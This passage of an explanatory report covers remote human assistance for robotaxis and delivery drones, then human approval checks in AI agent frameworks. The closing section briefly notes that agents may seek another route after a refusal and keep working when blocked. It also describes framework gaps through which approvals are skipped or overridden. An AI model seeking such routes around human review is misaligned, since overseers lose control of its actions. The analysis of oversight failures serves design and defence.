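*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency management departments, identifies three emergency responses that Waymo cars hindered. At 2:20 p.m. the first fire crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:32 p.m. firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where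 another Waymo car blocked the street in front of one of their units. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted the company about that car at 5:46 p.m., according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. The car at the substation blocked traffic hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog was probably not the cause.

San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. They spent most of that time on hold, including most of one 53-minute call. At a hearing on March 2, 2026, Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in assistance requests, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). The surge that left streets blocked therefore also made it harder for the city to report them. Waymo had some warning, because in June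 2025 dispatchers had made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in all, without an effective response until the mayor sent a text.

SFMTA acknowledges that the harm done by the cars is hard to separate from the harm done by the outage. The city took about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, and most were unrelated to robotaxis. But SFMTA found 42 separate reports of incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 concerned Waymo cars blocking public transit, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes.

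### Counting the stops

Waymo at first would not say how many times its cars had stalled, Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. It called the number a trade secret at a January hearing, and the judge reprimanded it, according to The Voice of San Francisco, citing the San Francisco Chronicle. On January 30 the company disclosed 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m.

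Waymo cars made over 1,500 stops, an average of almost two for each of the 829 that entered the area during those hours. SFCTA's account of the March hearing gives the 1,500 figure as the number of robotaxis that stalled, but that number cannot be higher than 829.

The number of stops is a poor measure of the disruption. The commission's definition covers stops in which the car cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo says the total includes cars that were only stuck in traffic or waiting behind another vehicle. The total also counts a two-minute stop the same as an hour-long one. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

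Staff or first responders had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually, according to SFCTA. Waymo reported in its filing that the car drove on after more than 96% of the stops, which leaves at most 63 that did not, so the two accounts are consistent if the number is exactly 63. Some of those cars were parked out of the way of traffic. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while SFMTA found records of at least four.

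The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no long wait. A robotaxi fleet can evidently handle most dark signals without long delays and still stop often enough to block city traffic.

### How the queue grows

A simple model shows how a staff large enough for most days can fall minutes behind. The number of assistants is Waymo's figure for February, not for the night of the blackout, and the other inputs are assumptions. Suppose 1,000 cars are driving in the affected area, each answer takes 30 seconds, and all 70 assistants are available to these cars. The assistants can then answer 140 requests a minute.

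Each car goes through a cycle in which it drives for a while, asks, and waits for an answer. When every assistant is busy, 140 cars complete the cycle each minute, so a full cycle takes 1,000/140 minutes, or about 7.1. Whatever part of the cycle a car does not spend driving, it spends waiting:

response time = 1,000/140 − driving time between requests.

| Driving time between requests | Answers per minute | Response time | Cars waiting at any moment |
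|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 17 | 30 seconds | 8 |
| 10 minutes | 95 | 30 seconds | 48 |
| 5 minutes | 140 (the limit) | 2.1 minutes | 300 |
| 1 minute | 140 (the limit) | 6.1 minutes | 860 |

The formula applies only to the last two rows. In the first two, the assistants keep up, and each car waits only the 30 seconds an answer takes (ignoring brief random bunching). A queue forms once the driving time falls below about 6.6 minutes. A fleet whose cars request help every ten minutes therefore seems to be under no strain, but if they request it every five minutes, 300 cars are stopped in the road.

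Real delays could easily be longer. The 70 assistants also serve Waymo's other cities, and each can handle only the types of request Waymo has certified them for. Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that sorting and assigning requests poorly could make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He also noticed that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. A car may receive its "go ahead" while the car in front is still waiting, and by the time the road clears, the first car may have to send another request. If a third of all answers were wasted this way, the response time in the five-minute case would rise from 2.1 minutes to 5.7.

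Planning from averages hides this danger. If 3,000 cars each ask once an hour, they send an average of 50 requests a minute, enough to occupy 25 assistants. If the cars ask independently, the standard deviation is about 7 requests a minute. A minute with 140 requests would then be almost 13 standard deviations above the mean, and in practice would never happen. But the requests in San Francisco had a common cause, a fire that knocked out the traffic signals across a whole district. Years of records from ordinary evenings would have contained little information about such an event.

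A fall in requests per mile can lead to longer waits in a blackout if Waymo cuts staff to match. Suppose that better software halves the ordinary requests and Waymo halves its staff to 35. Nobody would notice on a normal day. But in a blackout where cars still request help after five minutes of driving, the cycle would double to 14.3 minutes and the wait would grow from 2.1 minutes to 9.3. The lower staffing is safe only if the software also reduces requests in the situations that produce surges.

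### Fewer requests, more staff or an earlier pause

Waymo chose to reduce the requests. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its December 2025 account of the outage, the company said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was now refining them "to match our current scale". The checks had been effective during smaller outages, but more cars were now sending requests. The company gave no evidence that the assistants' answers had become less useful, though it maintained in its filing that the cars confidently recognise dark signals in most contexts.

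Instead of relying on individual checks, Waymo can now mark a whole region as blacked out, so that its cars treat a dark signal there as part of the outage. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the March hearing that cars in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo has also added internal alerts for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals.

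A single decision about the region thus replaces a separate check at each intersection. This may well be safer, since someone with a map of the outage knows more about it than an assistant looking at one dark light. But an assistant might also have noticed a police officer directing traffic, as officers did at some intersections that day, or a working signal that the cameras had missed. The car now has to detect these without help. A mistake in marking the region also affects every car in it, not just the one car an assistant would have wrongly cleared to proceed.

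In the model, the queue disappears without new staff if marking a region lets cars drive ten minutes between requests instead of one. But Waymo has to anticipate the type of emergency. Marking a region for a power cut would not reduce requests about cracked roads after an earthquake.

More staff would help with any kind of surge. To avoid a queue, the 1,000 cars in the model would need at least 91 assistants if each car asked for help after every five minutes of driving, and at least 333 if it asked after every minute. At $30 an hour around the clock, the extra assistants would cost about $5.5 million a year in the first case and $69 million in the second. Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who led the March hearing, wanted Waymo to be able to expand its workforce during emergencies. An on-call reserve is cheaper than permanent staff, but its members would have to log in quickly, since in December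 the suspension came only 55 minutes after the surge. More assistants would not have helped if the wireless network had failed along with the power, a possibility that Smith raises.

The third remedy is to take cars off the road before the staff are overwhelmed. The critic closest to this view is Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who specialises in automated vehicle safety. He called the blackout an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, and "entirely foreseeable", according to Smart Cities Dive. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, a later post on the school bus cases in Austin, he asks what criteria should make a company suspend operations.

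In the model, the queue disappears if the company removes 230 of the 1,000 cars in the five-minute case, or 790 in the one-minute case. The lost fares would be modest. Waymo's cars average about 0.8 paid trips an hour each, so pausing 829 of them two hours earlier would have lost it about 1,300 trips, or $26,000 in fares at an assumed $20 a trip. Even the smaller of the two staffing bills would cover the lost fares from about 200 such pauses a year.

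Pausing the service causes problems besides lost fares, though. Waymo did not cancel trips at once because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations, and a blackout is a bad time to leave someone on the street. Recalled cars also have to cross dark intersections on the way to the depot, sending requests to remote assistants as they go. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. A pause works much better if it starts before requests begin to queue, which means sometimes pausing unnecessarily.

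Two other companies told Markey what they do when remote assistants are overloaded or don't answer. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its assistants are and, when they are overloaded, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre. The number of cars on the road then depends on how many people are available to help them, whatever caused the surge. If nobody answers one of Aurora's driverless trucks, it carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Waymo's cars had no comparable fallback when nobody answered at the dark signals. They waited, which is tolerable for a few seconds but hard to count as a safe stop after several minutes in a live lane, as the section on vehicle rules explained.

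### The wrong answer in Austin

Some check-ins fail even when somebody answers promptly. The clearest case is the school bus incident of January 12, 2026, described at the start. NTSB investigators found from video that the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Four human drivers passed the bus before the remote assistant mistakenly answered "No", and a fifth followed the Waymo car past it.

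The assistant's answer led the car to leave a lawful stop and pass illegally, although the car might have decided to pass anyway without the check-in. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so it is unclear whether the assistant had a poor view, misread the question or answered too fast. Waymo measures its assistants on both speed and accuracy.

Every company that answered Markey told him that its vehicles would disregard dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his investigation, cites the Austin case as grounds for doubt. The type of advice may partly explain why the car followed it in Austin. Waymo's letter describes a car refusing an unsafe path, for instance by waiting for a cyclist to clear the route an assistant has proposed. The car can check that kind of advice against its own sensors. In Austin, the car had instead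 sent the assistant a factual question because its own evidence was inconclusive, so it had little basis for overruling the reply.

The software could still have given the reply less weight. Suppose, with invented figures, that it puts the chance of an actively loading school bus at 90% and that assistants answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After one "No", the chance that the bus is loading is still about 32%, because the car's evidence was strong and assistants are sometimes wrong. That is too high to justify driving past a stopped bus. A second "No" from an independent assistant would reduce the chance to about 2.4%. In practice, two assistants looking at the same poor image may well make the same mistake, so the second answer would reduce it by less. Asking twice also doubles the assistants' workload, which is manageable for school buses but would have overwhelmed them for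 dark signals.

*Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) lists the steps in a safe request for help. The software must detect the unusual situation and reduce the risk, then call for help over a reliable link. A skilled assistant must be available, must understand the scene, and must either have the authority to act or find someone who does. In San Francisco, too few assistants were available. In Austin, one was available but apparently did not understand the scene. Hiring more assistants would have fixed only the San Francisco failure, and pressing them to answer faster could have made the Austin failure more likely.

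Koopman also objects to the claim that assistants have no safety role because the software makes the final decision. He argues that if an assistant's answer affects what the car does, the assistant and the employer should be accountable to the degree that they avoidably contributed to any harm. Otherwise a company can blame the software, which cannot be held accountable, for accepting bad advice. He expects pressure to staff the work cheaply, like a call centre.

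The school bus violations in Austin do not show that most check-ins are harmful, or even that remote staff caused most of the violations. The school district has reported many, and the role of assistants in the others is not established. NTSB is also examining an incident on March 25, 2026, in which a Waymo car passed a school bus, according to Audacy. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, and Waymo refused. Remote assistants can also help after a crash. NTSB reports that after a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. An automatic fallback would be a poor substitute for this work, and the Cruise collision showed the danger of a car pulling over by itself after a crash.

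### The rates that companies withheld

No one outside the industry knows how often driverless cars need human help. Markey asked the seven companies for the number of assistance sessions per mile or per trip, and for the share of sessions that changed what the vehicle did, but all seven withheld the figures.

The companies gave different reasons for withholding the data. Waymo called the data trade secrets that would show competitors its engineering progress and growth plans. It also argued that the number of requests is "not material" to understanding the system's performance, since the car resolves most of them alone. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, said that its rate changes constantly and that companies do not measure it in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead. Nuro cited security, privacy and confidentiality. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies and that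 its procedures are adequate, and treated operational details as proprietary. Tesla left the question out of its numbered answers and referred to trade secrets in general terms. Motional and Zoox gave no rate and no specific reason, though Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%.

The argument about misleading comparisons has some merit. A cautious car that asks for confirmation it doesn't need will have a higher rate than a reckless car that never asks. If regulators or journalists ranked companies by this rate, each company would have another reason to remove check-ins, including useful ones. But that is a reason to publish more data alongside the rate, such as how long cars wait and how often the assistants are wrong. The trade-secret argument is weaker for waiting times on public streets, since anyone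 nearby can measure them.

Waymo also treats its ratio of assistants to vehicles as confidential and declined to give it at the March hearing, but readers can calculate it from two numbers in the company's letter to Markey. Whether a queue forms also depends on how often the cars ask for help in an emergency and how long each answer takes, and the letter gives neither figure.

Markey's report focuses more on the assistants' location and the connection delay. Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with assistants abroad. About half of its assistants are in the Philippines, and they need a local driving licence but not an American one. The median one-way delay was 250 milliseconds from abroad and 150 from the American centres. Such a delay could be dangerous when a person is steering a vehicle remotely, which Tesla allows its staff to do as a last resort at up to 10 miles per hour. It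 matters much less when a stationary car is waiting for advice. A two-minute queue is 480 times as long as the 250-millisecond delay. The assistant who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, not abroad.

### Rules since the blackout

Missy Cummings of George Mason University, another specialist in automated vehicles, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage showed that remote assistance needs to be regulated. San Francisco cannot do this itself because the state regulates robotaxis in California. In February 2026 the city asked the Public Utilities Commission to work with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles on requiring emergency plans scaled to the size of each fleet. Companies would test these plans with local agencies, update them as fleets grow, and disclose the number, length and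 location of their stops on request.

In January Waymo had told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that the proceeding needed to address. It also opposed a standard for how fast customer support must answer passengers, proposing instead that companies describe their expected response times in their safety plans. It argued that staffing and response times may vary as fleets grow and cars need less human help. That argument was about customer support staff, but it would apply equally well to remote assistants.

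The commission has started with other matters. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposed decision issued in September, covers exemptions, the reinstatement of permits, disclosure of operating areas, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but not assistant staffing or blackout planning. California law does set a standard for contact with first responders, which Mahmood told the March hearing is a response within 30 seconds. The city had reported a wait of about 50 minutes. The standard should help dispatchers reach the company, but it does not shorten the queue in which the cars themselves wait.

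In August 2026 the commission allowed Waymo to expand its service areas in the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and to start service in Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). As Waymo serves more cities, a local emergency affects a smaller share of its fleet, so assistants who normally serve other places can help. A statewide emergency, or a software fault common to all the cars, would remove that advantage.

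California has acted faster on driving errors than on staffing. On November 11, 2026, the Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after several had driven into construction zones. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the department found "an imminent hazard to public safety" and that Waymo then withdrew from freeways in all its markets. Construction zones are a standard reason for a car to request help. But if these cars entered the closed lanes without detecting them, nothing would have prompted a request, and an assistant who waits for requests would not have known about the problem.

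## Delivery drones that fly home when the link is lost

A robotaxi that loses contact with its remote staff can pull over and wait, but a delivery drone that hovers on propellers drains its battery even while staying still and has to land within minutes. If its radio link has failed, the pilot cannot direct it to a landing site, so the operator has to decide before take-off what the drone will do.

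A delivery drone that loses its link usually returns to base. Operators need this fallback however many pilots they employ, because even a pilot watching one drone cannot steer it without a link. But a drone that can get home without a pilot can also fly unattended while its pilot is busy with another drone, so the fallback also lets operators assign more drones to each pilot.

### From lost contact to landing

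Delivery companies' procedures differ in detail, but ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for small drones, shows the general sequence. The ground station sends the drone a brief signal at regular intervals, and after about five seconds without one, the software treats the link as lost. A shorter limit would send drones home whenever a building briefly blocked the signal, but a longer one would leave them unsupervised for longer.

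After the link is lost, some autopilots make the drone hover for a few seconds in case contact returns. The drone then climbs to a preset height, unless it is already higher, and flies straight to its launch point. ArduPilot's default height is 15 metres, which is too low for most towns, so the operator has to raise it above the local obstacles. The operator can also enter alternative landing sites, and the drone will divert to one if it is closer than the launch point. It hovers briefly above the landing site, descends, and switches off its motors when it detects the ground.

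A low battery can interrupt this sequence, because the operator can set a charge level at which the drone lands wherever it is.

| Step | Fixed before take-off | Worked out in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the loss | How many seconds of silence count as a lost link | Whether that time has passed |
| Waiting | How long to hold position | Whether contact has returned |
| Climbing | The return height | Whether the drone is already above it |
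| Returning or diverting | The possible landing sites and the rule for choosing one | Which site the rule selects, and the heading that reaches it in the wind |
| Landing | The landing spot, and the charge that forces an early landing | The descent and the moment of touchdown |

Everything in the last column is measurement or arithmetic, and nobody checks during the flight whether home is still a good place to go.

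### A decision made in advance

The human check-in now happens during flight planning rather than when the link is lost. This helps because a planner has maps, colleagues and several hours to choose a return height, while a pilot watching ten aircraft may have seconds.

The disadvantage of a preset return route is that it can be out of date. On October 1, 2025, two Amazon delivery drones struck the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, one soon after the other. There was no report of a lost link, but a preset return route is just as vulnerable to a crane that went up after the route was planned. A pilot watching live video might notice the crane, while the planner would know about it only if somebody reported it.

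Mistakes in the plan can also stay hidden for a long time. As an invented example, suppose one flight in 1,000 loses its link and 2% of the possible return routes cross a tower taller than the preset height. That height would then cause a collision about once in 50,000 flights. Pilots handling lost links would make more varied mistakes, and the company would probably hear about some of them sooner. An operator can find such errors earlier by simulating a return from every point on its routes, or by ordering returns on test flights.

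### From one drone per pilot to ten

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft* (2021) bars anyone from acting as the remote pilot of more than one drone at the same time. Companies that want an exception apply for a waiver. Wing, Alphabet's drone delivery company, has received several that lift the limit, including the agency's *Certificate of Waiver*.

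In 2019, Flytrex, a smaller delivery company, had one person for each drone, according to a Wall Street Journal article reproduced by The Lowdown Blog (2019). Its chief executive, Yariv Bash, expected that one person would eventually handle a dozen. He also said that for at least the next decade a human would have to pay attention throughout each drone's flight, because of "a really long tail of really weird situations".

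Seven years later, a Flytrex pilot in Texas named Trevor Wischnewsky was watching up to ten drones at once. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a profile of him in MIT Technology Review, describes his job as closer to air traffic control than to flying. The drones serve homes and businesses within three miles, and he follows them from an operations centre using data from GPS, lasers and other sensors. Ten is close to Bash's dozen, but a pilot watching ten drones can give each only a tenth of his attention on average.

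Inspection drones have gone further. The Droning Company's *Percepto Gets FAA Approval to Operate Drone Fleet with One Operator* (2023) announced that in November 2023 the FAA allowed Percepto, which monitors industrial sites, to fly up to 30 drones with one pilot. Percepto had previously needed one pilot per drone. The new ratio isn't a good guide for delivery drones, since an industrial site usually has fewer passers-by than a suburb.

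Wischnewsky's own example of an intervention involves weather, the most common hazard in his work, rather than a lost link. The wind picked up seconds after a drone took off, and he decided to bring it back, which he did safely. Unlike a lost link, worsening weather is a matter of degree, and a person may recognise it before any preset limit triggers a return.

### What a pilot costs per flight

Suppose a pilot costs $30 an hour and a delivery takes 12 minutes, enough for a drone to fly three miles out and three miles back at 30 miles per hour. Each flight then takes $6 of pilot time, divided by the number of drones the pilot is watching.

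| Drones per pilot | Pilot cost per flight |
|---|---|
| 1 | $6.00 |
| 10 | $0.60 |
| 30 | $0.20 |

These costs hold only if the pilot always has the maximum number of drones in the air. If a pilot who is allowed to watch ten drones averages only four over a shift, each flight costs $1.50.

At $6 a flight, the pilot alone could cost more than many customers would pay for delivery, so a company with one pilot per drone has a strong reason to give each pilot more drones. Going from one drone per pilot to ten saves $5.40 a flight, but going from ten to 30 saves only another $0.40. If a serious accident costs $1 million, the first change saves money overall if it causes fewer than one extra accident in about 185,000 flights, and the second only if it causes fewer than one in 2.5 million. An operator would need a great many flights to show that it had met the second limit.

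The smaller saving still matters to a large company. At 10,000 flights a day, $0.40 a flight comes to about $1.5 million a year.

### Part 108

The FAA wants to replace individual waivers with a general rule, Part 108, for flights beyond visual line of sight, in which the pilot cannot see the drone. It published the proposal on August 7, 2025. An executive order required a final rule within 240 days, in early April 2026, according to DLA Piper's legal summary, *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025). The FAA missed that date. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on December 3 that the White House had been reviewing the final rule since July 10. Congress set a separate deadline of December 7.

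The proposal shifts responsibility from the individual pilot to the company. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two required positions: an operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety and security, and flight coordinators, who oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary. Neither needs a pilot's certificate. According to Pilot Institute, a coordinator would need five hours' experience with the model of drone and could work up to 14 hours a day and 50 a week. Flytrex's present requirements are much stricter. Its pilots hold an FAA drone certificate and complete several weeks of training so they can take over a drone if needed.

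Pilot Institute, a training company that stands to gain from stricter rules, has criticised the low requirements. It compared them with those for airline dispatchers, who need a certificate and 200 hours of training (DroneXL, 2025). Industry groups also objected to the simplified controls, warning that having coordinators give high-level commands through automated systems effectively rules out direct manual control (DLA Piper, 2025).

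Manual control would be useless after a lost link, and steering one drone by hand would distract a coordinator from the other nine. But it could still help with the strange cases Bash had in mind, if the link works and the coordinator has kept up the skill. Five hours of supervised experience is not much preparation for that, and long shifts of watching may make the coordinator even less ready.

The proposal apparently sets no fixed number of drones per person. According to Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, the test is whether a coordinator can manage the assigned aircraft safely in both normal and emergency conditions. The manufacturer's manual would state a ratio of aircraft to coordinators, and the FAA would evaluate, case by case, plans to fly several drones at once. However, Zoldi, in *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, reports industry panellists' complaint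 that in some contexts the proposal would still allow only one drone per supervisor, even for companies that already run large fleets under waivers.

A delivery company could have up to 100 active drones under a permit, the simpler of two kinds of approval, and would need an operating certificate for more. This limit does little to determine how many drones each coordinator oversees, because the company could staff 100 drones with ten coordinators or with four.

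The words "emergency conditions" could matter more than any of these numbers. Suppose a squall reaches ten drones at once, each needs a decision within a minute, and each decision takes the coordinator 20 seconds. The coordinator can handle three, and the other seven have to manage on their own, so whether one person can safely oversee ten drones depends mostly on how good the drones' fallback is. A regulator who looked only at how busy coordinators are on ordinary days would approve too many drones per coordinator. Waymo's staff fell behind in San Francisco because of the same kind of surge in requests.

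The fact sheet calls for adequate communications coverage and for procedures to follow when the link is lost, but it does not name a particular manoeuvre. Operators would also need FAA approval of the area where they plan to fly, including its boundaries, landing areas and approximate number of daily flights. This would let the FAA examine the plan before any drone relies on it.

Operators would have to report lost communication and unplanned or precautionary landings. This requirement is broader than the item on failed stops in the UN vehicle rules, which a car can satisfy by stopping in a dangerous place. If the final rule keeps these duties, the FAA will learn about many fallbacks that ended harmlessly and could use those reports to find weak plans before an accident.

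### When home is the wrong place to go

Flying home makes sense only if it is less dangerous than landing immediately. Let r be the chance of a serious accident in each minute of flight, t the minutes needed to get home, and q the chance of a serious accident when landing at an unprepared spot. If landing at home carries almost no risk, the drone should return when r × t is less than q.

Suppose home is six minutes away and one unprepared landing in 1,000 injures somebody. A healthy drone with a one in 100,000 chance of an accident each minute has a total risk of six in 100,000 on the way home, far less than the risk of landing immediately. If a failing motor raises the chance to one in 1,000 each minute, the flight home is six times as dangerous as landing. Losing the link barely changes the chance of an accident by itself, so the drone should normally fly home. But whatever cut the link,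 such as water in the electronics, may also have damaged the aircraft. In that case, the software needs to recognise the second fault to make the right choice.

Wind can also make the calculation wrong for a drone that is working properly. A drone with an airspeed of 30 miles per hour and a 15 mile-per-hour tailwind covers three miles in four minutes. The return against the same wind takes 12. The round trip takes 16 minutes instead of the 12 it would take in still air, and three-quarters of that time comes after the drone reaches the customer. If the operator sets the battery reserve for calm weather, a drone could turn back correctly and still come down short of home.

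A drone flying itself home can also hit other aircraft. On the evening of September 21, 2017, a hobbyist in Brooklyn was flying a DJI Phantom 4 about two and a half miles away when he pressed the button for automatic return. The drone turned towards home and soon hit a US Army Black Hawk helicopter near Staten Island, at about 300 feet. The collision dented a rotor blade, but the helicopter landed safely. The NTSB did not blame the return function. It attributed the accident to the pilot's failure to see and avoid the helicopter because he had deliberately flown the drone out of sight. But the function flew a route that took no account of other traffic, and nobody was watching. The pilot assumed the drone had come down in the water and learned of the collision only when investigators contacted him.

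Delivery companies can better avoid such accidents, at least with each other. Around Dallas, they share flight data over an automated network. sUAS News' *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026), a company announcement, reports nearly 10,000 flights a month that overlap with those of other operators. A sudden return can take a drone outside the airspace it reserved, and without a link it may be unable to send the others a new plan. The operator can avoid this by reserving both the outbound and return routes, although that leaves less room for other operators.

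Crewed aircraft are harder to plan around. Under the Part 108 proposal, drones would automatically avoid aircraft that broadcast their position. In many places away from airports and dense cities, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast would have to give way to the drone. A helicopter pilot may struggle to spot a small drone in time to give way, and the drone might not detect the helicopter. The FAA reopened public comment on these provisions in January 2026.

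A base station failure or a storm can send many drones home at once. Suppose ten arrive together at a site with one landing pad, each landing takes 30 seconds, and each drone has three minutes of battery left. The first lands immediately, the seventh lands just as its battery runs out, and the last three have to come down somewhere else. More pads, larger reserves or several return sites would prevent this if they were in place before the failure. A display over Melbourne's Docklands in July 2023 shows how quickly a common cause can affect a whole fleet. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the wind exceeded the aircraft's limits and 427 of the 500 drones were lost.

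Landing early can also be hazardous. In September 2022 a Wing drone carrying food made a precautionary landing on power lines near Brisbane, and about 2,000 customers lost electricity. Prepared landing sites along the route would reduce the risks of both long return flights and improvised landings. But the operator would have to find and survey the sites and keep them clear, and would pay for this even on days when no link fails.

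## Retries and fallbacks in software agent frameworks

Software agents usually have no preset plan for failures, unlike delivery drones, which follow a plan set before take-off if they lose their link. When an agent's action fails, a language model uses the error message to choose the next step, and the developer's settings determine whether a person is ever told about the failure.

Developers often build agents with a framework, a library of ready-made code that handles the routine parts. The framework's defaults matter a lot because a developer in a hurry will leave them unchanged.

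### How an agent runs

An agent consists of a language model, a set of tools and a loop that connects them. Tools are functions the model can request, such as sending an email or querying a database. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes the loop in its Agents SDK, one of the main frameworks. The program sends the task to the model. If the reply requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer without requesting a tool. Anthropic describes the same loop in its Claude Agent SDK, where a question about which files exist takes one or two rounds and a large code change can take dozens of tool calls.

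In this loop, an error is usually just another result for the model to read. Google Cloud points out that an agent can recover from many tool errors, for example by reading the error message from a failed data query and correcting the query. The basic loop does not send the failure to a person. OpenAI's framework lets the developer cap the number of rounds, and a run that exceeds the cap ends with an error. The developer can replace that error with a closing message to the user, for instance that the agent could not finish and needs a narrower request.

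### Where a person can fit in

The most direct check-in is approval before a tool call. In the customer support example in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the developer marks the tool for cancelling orders as needing approval, and when the model requests it, the run stops before the tool executes. LangChain, which makes the LangChain and LangGraph frameworks, gives the reviewer up to four options: approve the call, edit it, reject it, or respond with their own text. The last option is meant for tools that ask the user a question. If a reviewer mistakenly uses it to refuse a call, the model receives the refusal as the output of a successful tool call.

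A developer can also pause the agent in the middle of a task. LangGraph represents an agent as a graph of steps called nodes, and any node can save the agent's state and wait for input. Waiting uses few resources. Cloudflare, which hosts software for other companies, offers an approval step that can last for months without keeping the agent running.

With trigger-based escalation, an agent asks a human for approval only in specified cases. OpenAI's *휴먼인더루프 (HITL)*, the Korean edition of its guide to human approval, shows an email tool that asks for approval only if the subject line contains the word "refund". Such triggers are easy to build and understand, but they catch only the cases the developer thought of, so an email with the subject "your money back" would be sent without review.

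Finally, a person can review the work afterwards. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode in which the agent edits files freely and the developer reads the changes later. This suits text under version control, which keeps earlier versions. But Anthropic notes that the mode also allows commands that delete files in the project folder. Version control cannot restore a deleted file that nobody added to it.

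In OpenAI's agent framework, an automatic check on incoming requests covers only the first agent in a chain, and a check on outputs covers only the agent that writes the final answer. If the first agent hands a complaint to a second one that issues refunds, neither check examines the refund. OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that causes the side effect.

### What happens when nobody answers

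| Framework | A tool for which the developer has set no rule | A request that nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | Runs | The agent waits indefinitely |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Runs | The run stays paused until the application supplies an answer |
| Claude Agent SDK, in its default mode | Runs if it needs no approval, as with reading project files; otherwise the framework refuses it | The run does not wait, because the framework has already refused the call |

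The first two frameworks wait for an answer, but only about tools that the developer has listed. According to *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*, LangChain's reference page for its approval component, a tool missing from the list is approved automatically. An operator that wants fewer check-ins can therefore leave a tool off the list instead of letting actions proceed when the reviewer is absent. A team can also do this by accident if it gives the agent a new tool and forgets to update the list.

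When a reviewer doesn't reply, waiting is the cautious choice, but the approval may be out of date when it arrives. LangChain advises checking prices, stock and policies again after a long pause, before the agent acts on the answer. OpenAI suggests storing a version number with each pending request, because the model, its instructions or its tools may have changed by the time somebody replies. The reviewer also has to be told about the request. Temporal, whose software manages long-running processes, provides sample code in *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* that prints the notification in a terminal. A real deployment would send an email or a chat message.

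A developer who sets a deadline for human review has to choose what happens when it passes. For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises refusing the action if the review times out or the reviewer is unavailable, which engineers call failing closed. Letting the action proceed may be tolerable for saving a draft, but not for anything more serious, because actions would then be approved without review whenever there were too few reviewers.

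*Let the Agent Do It?* found that an agent may look for another route to its goal after a refusal. OpenAI lets developers write the message that the model receives after a refusal. In its example, a user asks an agent to delete a live production database, and the message tells the agent to ask for confirmation or propose something safer. The message may help, but the model may not follow it. When an automated approver repeatedly blocks an unattended Claude Code run, the blocked action does not happen, but the agent keeps working.

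Small programming errors can also disable a check-in that looks correct. LangGraph pauses an agent by raising an exception, the same kind of signal programs use to report errors. If a developer tries to make the agent more robust by wrapping the step in code that catches every exception, that code also catches the pause, and the request never reaches a person.

Another such error involves LangChain's conditional approvals, in which a function determines whether a tool call needs review. The function runs again when the agent resumes, and if its result has changed, the tool runs and the framework ignores the reviewer's answer, even a rejection. Suppose a company requires approval only outside office hours. The agent requests a transfer at 2 a.m., and a reviewer rejects it at 9 a.m. Because the office is now open, the function no longer requires review, and the transfer goes ahead. LangChain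 warns developers that the function must always return the same result for the same call.

### The arithmetic of retries

A retry repeats a failed tool call before the error reaches the model or a person. LangChain has an optional component that retries a failed call up to two times. If both retries fail, the component by default passes the error message to the model so that it can try to recover. It can instead be set to stop the agent, but neither setting includes a request for human help.

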